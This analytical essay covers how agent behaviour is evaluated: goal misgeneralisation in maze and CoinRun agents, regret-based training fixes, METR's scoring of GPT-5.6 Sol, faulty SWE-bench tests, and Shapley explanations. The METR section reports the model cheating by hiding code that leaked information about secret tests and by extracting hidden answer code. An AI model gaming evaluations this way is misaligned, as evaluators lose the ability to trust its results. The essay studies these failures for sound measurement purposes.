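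The network's value estimate suggested a different goal. It was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from this estimate would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

Sometimes the training does not settle which behaviour counts as a failure. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. Choosing the gem is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, but a success if they wanted it to find yellow things.

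Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by recording choices without marking them right or wrong. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in 8 × 8 mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and modelled the choice as

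P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, although no training episode had rewarded a preference between such objects.

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so we cannot assume that agents generally favour either. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same task with the same reward and still choose differently in a new maze, because the final reward function does not fully specify what a policy pursues.

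If the policy is small enough to read, an analyst may be able to predict the failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck in tests where the goal or the lava had been moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation. But if the agent gets stuck before it reaches the top right corner, it also fails when success is defined as reaching that corner, and Langosco and colleagues would call that a capability failure.

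### How many moved coins are enough?

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the CoinRun experiment in which scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why a few such levels may not be enough. They call the designers' goal the true goal and the accidental alternative the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does clearly worse on the true goal.

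Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best return can therefore end with this policy whenever α ≤ ε. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, the loss is at most 0.01. For the same reason, the average return did not reveal the failures of the agent that could not collect pills in the north of the maze.

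The researchers then trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze, varying α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.00001 to 0.1. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, and in one with keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In a third maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

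The remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best achievable. Levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, such as those where the cheese has been moved, quickly show high regret. When a program computed the best return exactly, the most flexible version of the method led the agent to the right goal at every nonzero share of these levels tested, even one in 100,000. When the program had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past results, the same version did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. The agent had rarely done well in the distinguishing levels, so its regret there looked small.

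The method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare levels. If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end, running past a moved coin would produce no regret, and the program would not prioritize that level.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

The CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward it had trained on. In reward hacking, by contrast, an agent scores well on a stand-in for the real objective but badly on the objective itself. Evaluators of language-model agents have to decide how to score runs that involve reward hacking.

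METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this decision in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, records how consistently the model completes each, and calculates the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not the agent's running time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

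METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

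| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The last is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. The first and last rows use the same runs, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between them.

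To see how the scoring has such a large effect, take a single task. Let h be the share of runs in which the model succeeds honestly and c the share in which it cheats. The three success rates are

h if cheating is failure, h / (1 − c) if cheating runs are discarded, and h + c if cheating is success

The middle figure always lies between the other two, or equals one of them. Here is an invented model with ten runs at each of three task lengths:

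| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Cheating fails | Cheating discarded | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 32 hours | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The success rate falls to 50% on 8-hour tasks under the first rule and on 32-hour tasks under the second, but it never falls that low under the third. The choice of scoring rule matters most for long tasks because this model cheats most on them.

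### What a discarded run takes with it

Discarding the cheating runs can bias the success rate, because the model's behaviour then determines which runs count. At 32 hours, the invented model's 50% success rate is based on only two of its ten runs. If the model cheats mainly when it cannot find a proper solution, most of the discarded runs would have been failures, so the remaining rate is too high. If it also cheats on tasks it could have solved, counting those runs as failures instead makes the rate too low.

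Discarding the cheating runs changes the sample of environments as well as the scoring rule. It left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The remaining tasks may also have fewer loopholes. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole rise from 11.3 to 71 hours to a more lenient definition of success.

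Most people who ask what the model can do probably want to know how often it would succeed if it could not cheat. None of the three rules measures this, but two of them give limits if METR detected all the cheating and closing the loopholes would not affect the other runs. The success rate on a task would then be between h, if every cheating run would otherwise have failed, and h + c, if every one would have succeeded.

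To narrow the range, METR could close the loopholes and rerun the same model with the same scoring, which would change the environment but keep the policy and the outcome definition fixed. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions affect how often models cheat, so rerunning the tasks with clearer rules would also be useful. The comparison with other public models in the same agent software is good evidence that the high rate of cheating depends heavily on this policy, even though the loopholes belong to the environment.

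The scoring rule also affects how the model ranks. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead, but a fair comparison would also have to rescore the other models' runs. METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

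### Correct code that fails the tests

A scoring rule can also reject good work. SWE-bench takes real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and the change counts as a success if it passes tests the agent never sees. These tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

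OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
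|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation ("narrow") | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for things the description leaves out ("wide") | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. The auditors picked tasks that a model often failed, and a test that rejects correct code is a common reason for frequent failure. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Some of those may also have narrow tests, which o3 passed because its solutions happened to take the required form.

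Even 16.4% is a lot of faulty tasks for a benchmark where the top score at the time was 80.9%, or about 95 failures. If all 82 faulty tasks were among those failures, the model's policy could be responsible for only about 13 of them.

### A repair for something that was not broken

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram-drawing component use type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which isn't named in the task description. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails with an import error before the tests check what its code does.

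One example of wide tests comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The original programmer fixed three problems in one function at once, and the tests check all three, but the description given to the agent covers only one. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the problem described and then failed the tests for the other two.

The log of such a run shows a failed test, and replaying the run with one action changed can wrongly suggest that the agent made a mistake. If the new action names the function get_annotation, the run may succeed every time, while the placebo with the original name always fails. The repair score would then be 100 points, although the change makes the code no better.

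To reveal the faulty test, an engineer has to keep the agent's code fixed and change the test. For pylint, the engineer could edit the tests to import the function under the name the agent gave it. For sympy, the engineer could drop the tests for the two problems that the description leaves out. If the same code then passes, the failure came from the outcome definition. If it still fails the tests of what the description asks for, the policy is at fault.

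OpenAI's auditors used their judgement to decide whether a correct solution could fail each task's tests. Such judgements can be wrong, as three engineers had reviewed each of these tasks in 2024 and approved them. The second audit is more credible because it had at least six reviewers and a recheck, but other experts might still disagree about how much a competent programmer should infer from a short description.

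Faulty tests can also make a policy look better than it is. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. To check how common such memorization was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about every task, over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of the descriptions or the original fixes for some tasks. A model that has seen the answer can meet a faulty test's unstated requirements, so it can outscore a model that programs better but has not seen the answer.

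The audit also affects how to interpret the replays by Shen and colleagues, who chose SWE-bench Verified tasks that their agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. If a test accepts only one of several reasonable solutions, an agent that varies its approach will pass some of the time, and its chance of success will fall when it settles on a solution the test rejects. In the data, this fall would look the same as one caused by adopting a wrong idea about the bug. Comparing their tasks with the ones OpenAI found faulty would show how often this could have happened.

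OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well. Unlike the 59.4% figure, this percentage covers the full public set.

### Doing, achieving and predicting

Rescoring an episode changes what an agent achieved but not what it did. Beechey and colleagues make this distinction in their explanations, which divide credit among the features an agent observes, such as the arrow and the distance on a road sign. They define three games, in Shapley's sense. Each game assigns a number to every set C of features, and the Shapley values divide the difference between the number when all the features are known and the number when none are.

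- The behaviour game gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s if it knows only the features in C. This is the average of π(S, a) over all the states S that share those features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.
- The outcome game gives the expected return from s if the agent knows only the features in C whenever it is in s, and acts as usual everywhere else.
- The prediction game gives an observer's best estimate of the return from s, based only on the features in C, while the agent itself acts as usual.

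In the full version of their road-sign example, a self-driving car comes to two junctions. The first sign has an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the second has an arrow to the left and a distance of 2 miles. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the car expects 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second. The two turnings at the first junction are equally good, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode. Here the arrow and the distance receive equal shares in every game:

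| Share of each feature | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and the two features share that increase of 0.5. But the car earns 8 points whichever way it turns, so neither feature gets credit for the outcome. At the second junction, a car that guessed would earn 9 or −1, an average of 4, so the features share a gain of 5. The prediction shares are measured from the difference between each junction's return and 8.5, the average for the two junctions.

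Now suppose the left-hand route from the first junction carries a toll of 2 points and the car's policy stays the same. Turning left would earn 6 and guessing would earn 7 on average, so the sign now adds 1 point and each feature's outcome share rises from 0 to 0.5. The behaviour shares remain 0.25 because the behaviour game does not involve the reward. A toll that the car's policy ignores should not change the explanation of why the car turned right.

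The moved coin illustrates the opposite of the first junction: a feature that changes what an agent achieves and has no effect on what it does. Suppose a coin worth 10 points lies either on the path or on a ledge, equally often, and the agent chooses once between running and climbing. Running collects only a coin on the path, and climbing only one on the ledge. When the coin is on the ledge, its position receives these shares:

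| Agent | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Goes wherever the coin is | +0.5 | +5 | 0 |

The first agent earns nothing here, and would have earned 10 with the coin on the path. The coin's position still gets an outcome share of zero, because the outcome game counts a feature's influence only through the agent's choices, and this agent ignores the position. The position does help an observer predict the return. The second agent always earns 10, so the coin's position doesn't help predict its return, but it is essential to achieving that return. Beechey and colleagues found the same pattern in noughts and crosses. A perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so no square helps predict the result, but the two squares from which the opponent threatens to win matter most to achieving the draw.

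These games average over the states the agent visits, so they cannot separate features that always occur together. The car in the example follows the arrows, but the distance gets as much credit for its behaviour. In the original grass-sand mazes, the floor and the pill would each receive 0.25, whether the agent followed the floor or the pill.

Beechey and colleagues also describe a version that combines features independently, for example a pill on the left with the "wrong" floor. For the agent that follows the floor, this version would assign 0.5 to the floor and 0 to the pill. They prefer the first version because some combinations may not be valid states, and the policy's response to those would mean little. That is a good reason to be careful with arbitrary combinations. But a maze with the other floor and a level with the coin in the middle are both playable, and in each case only a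 combination missing from training revealed what the agent had learned.
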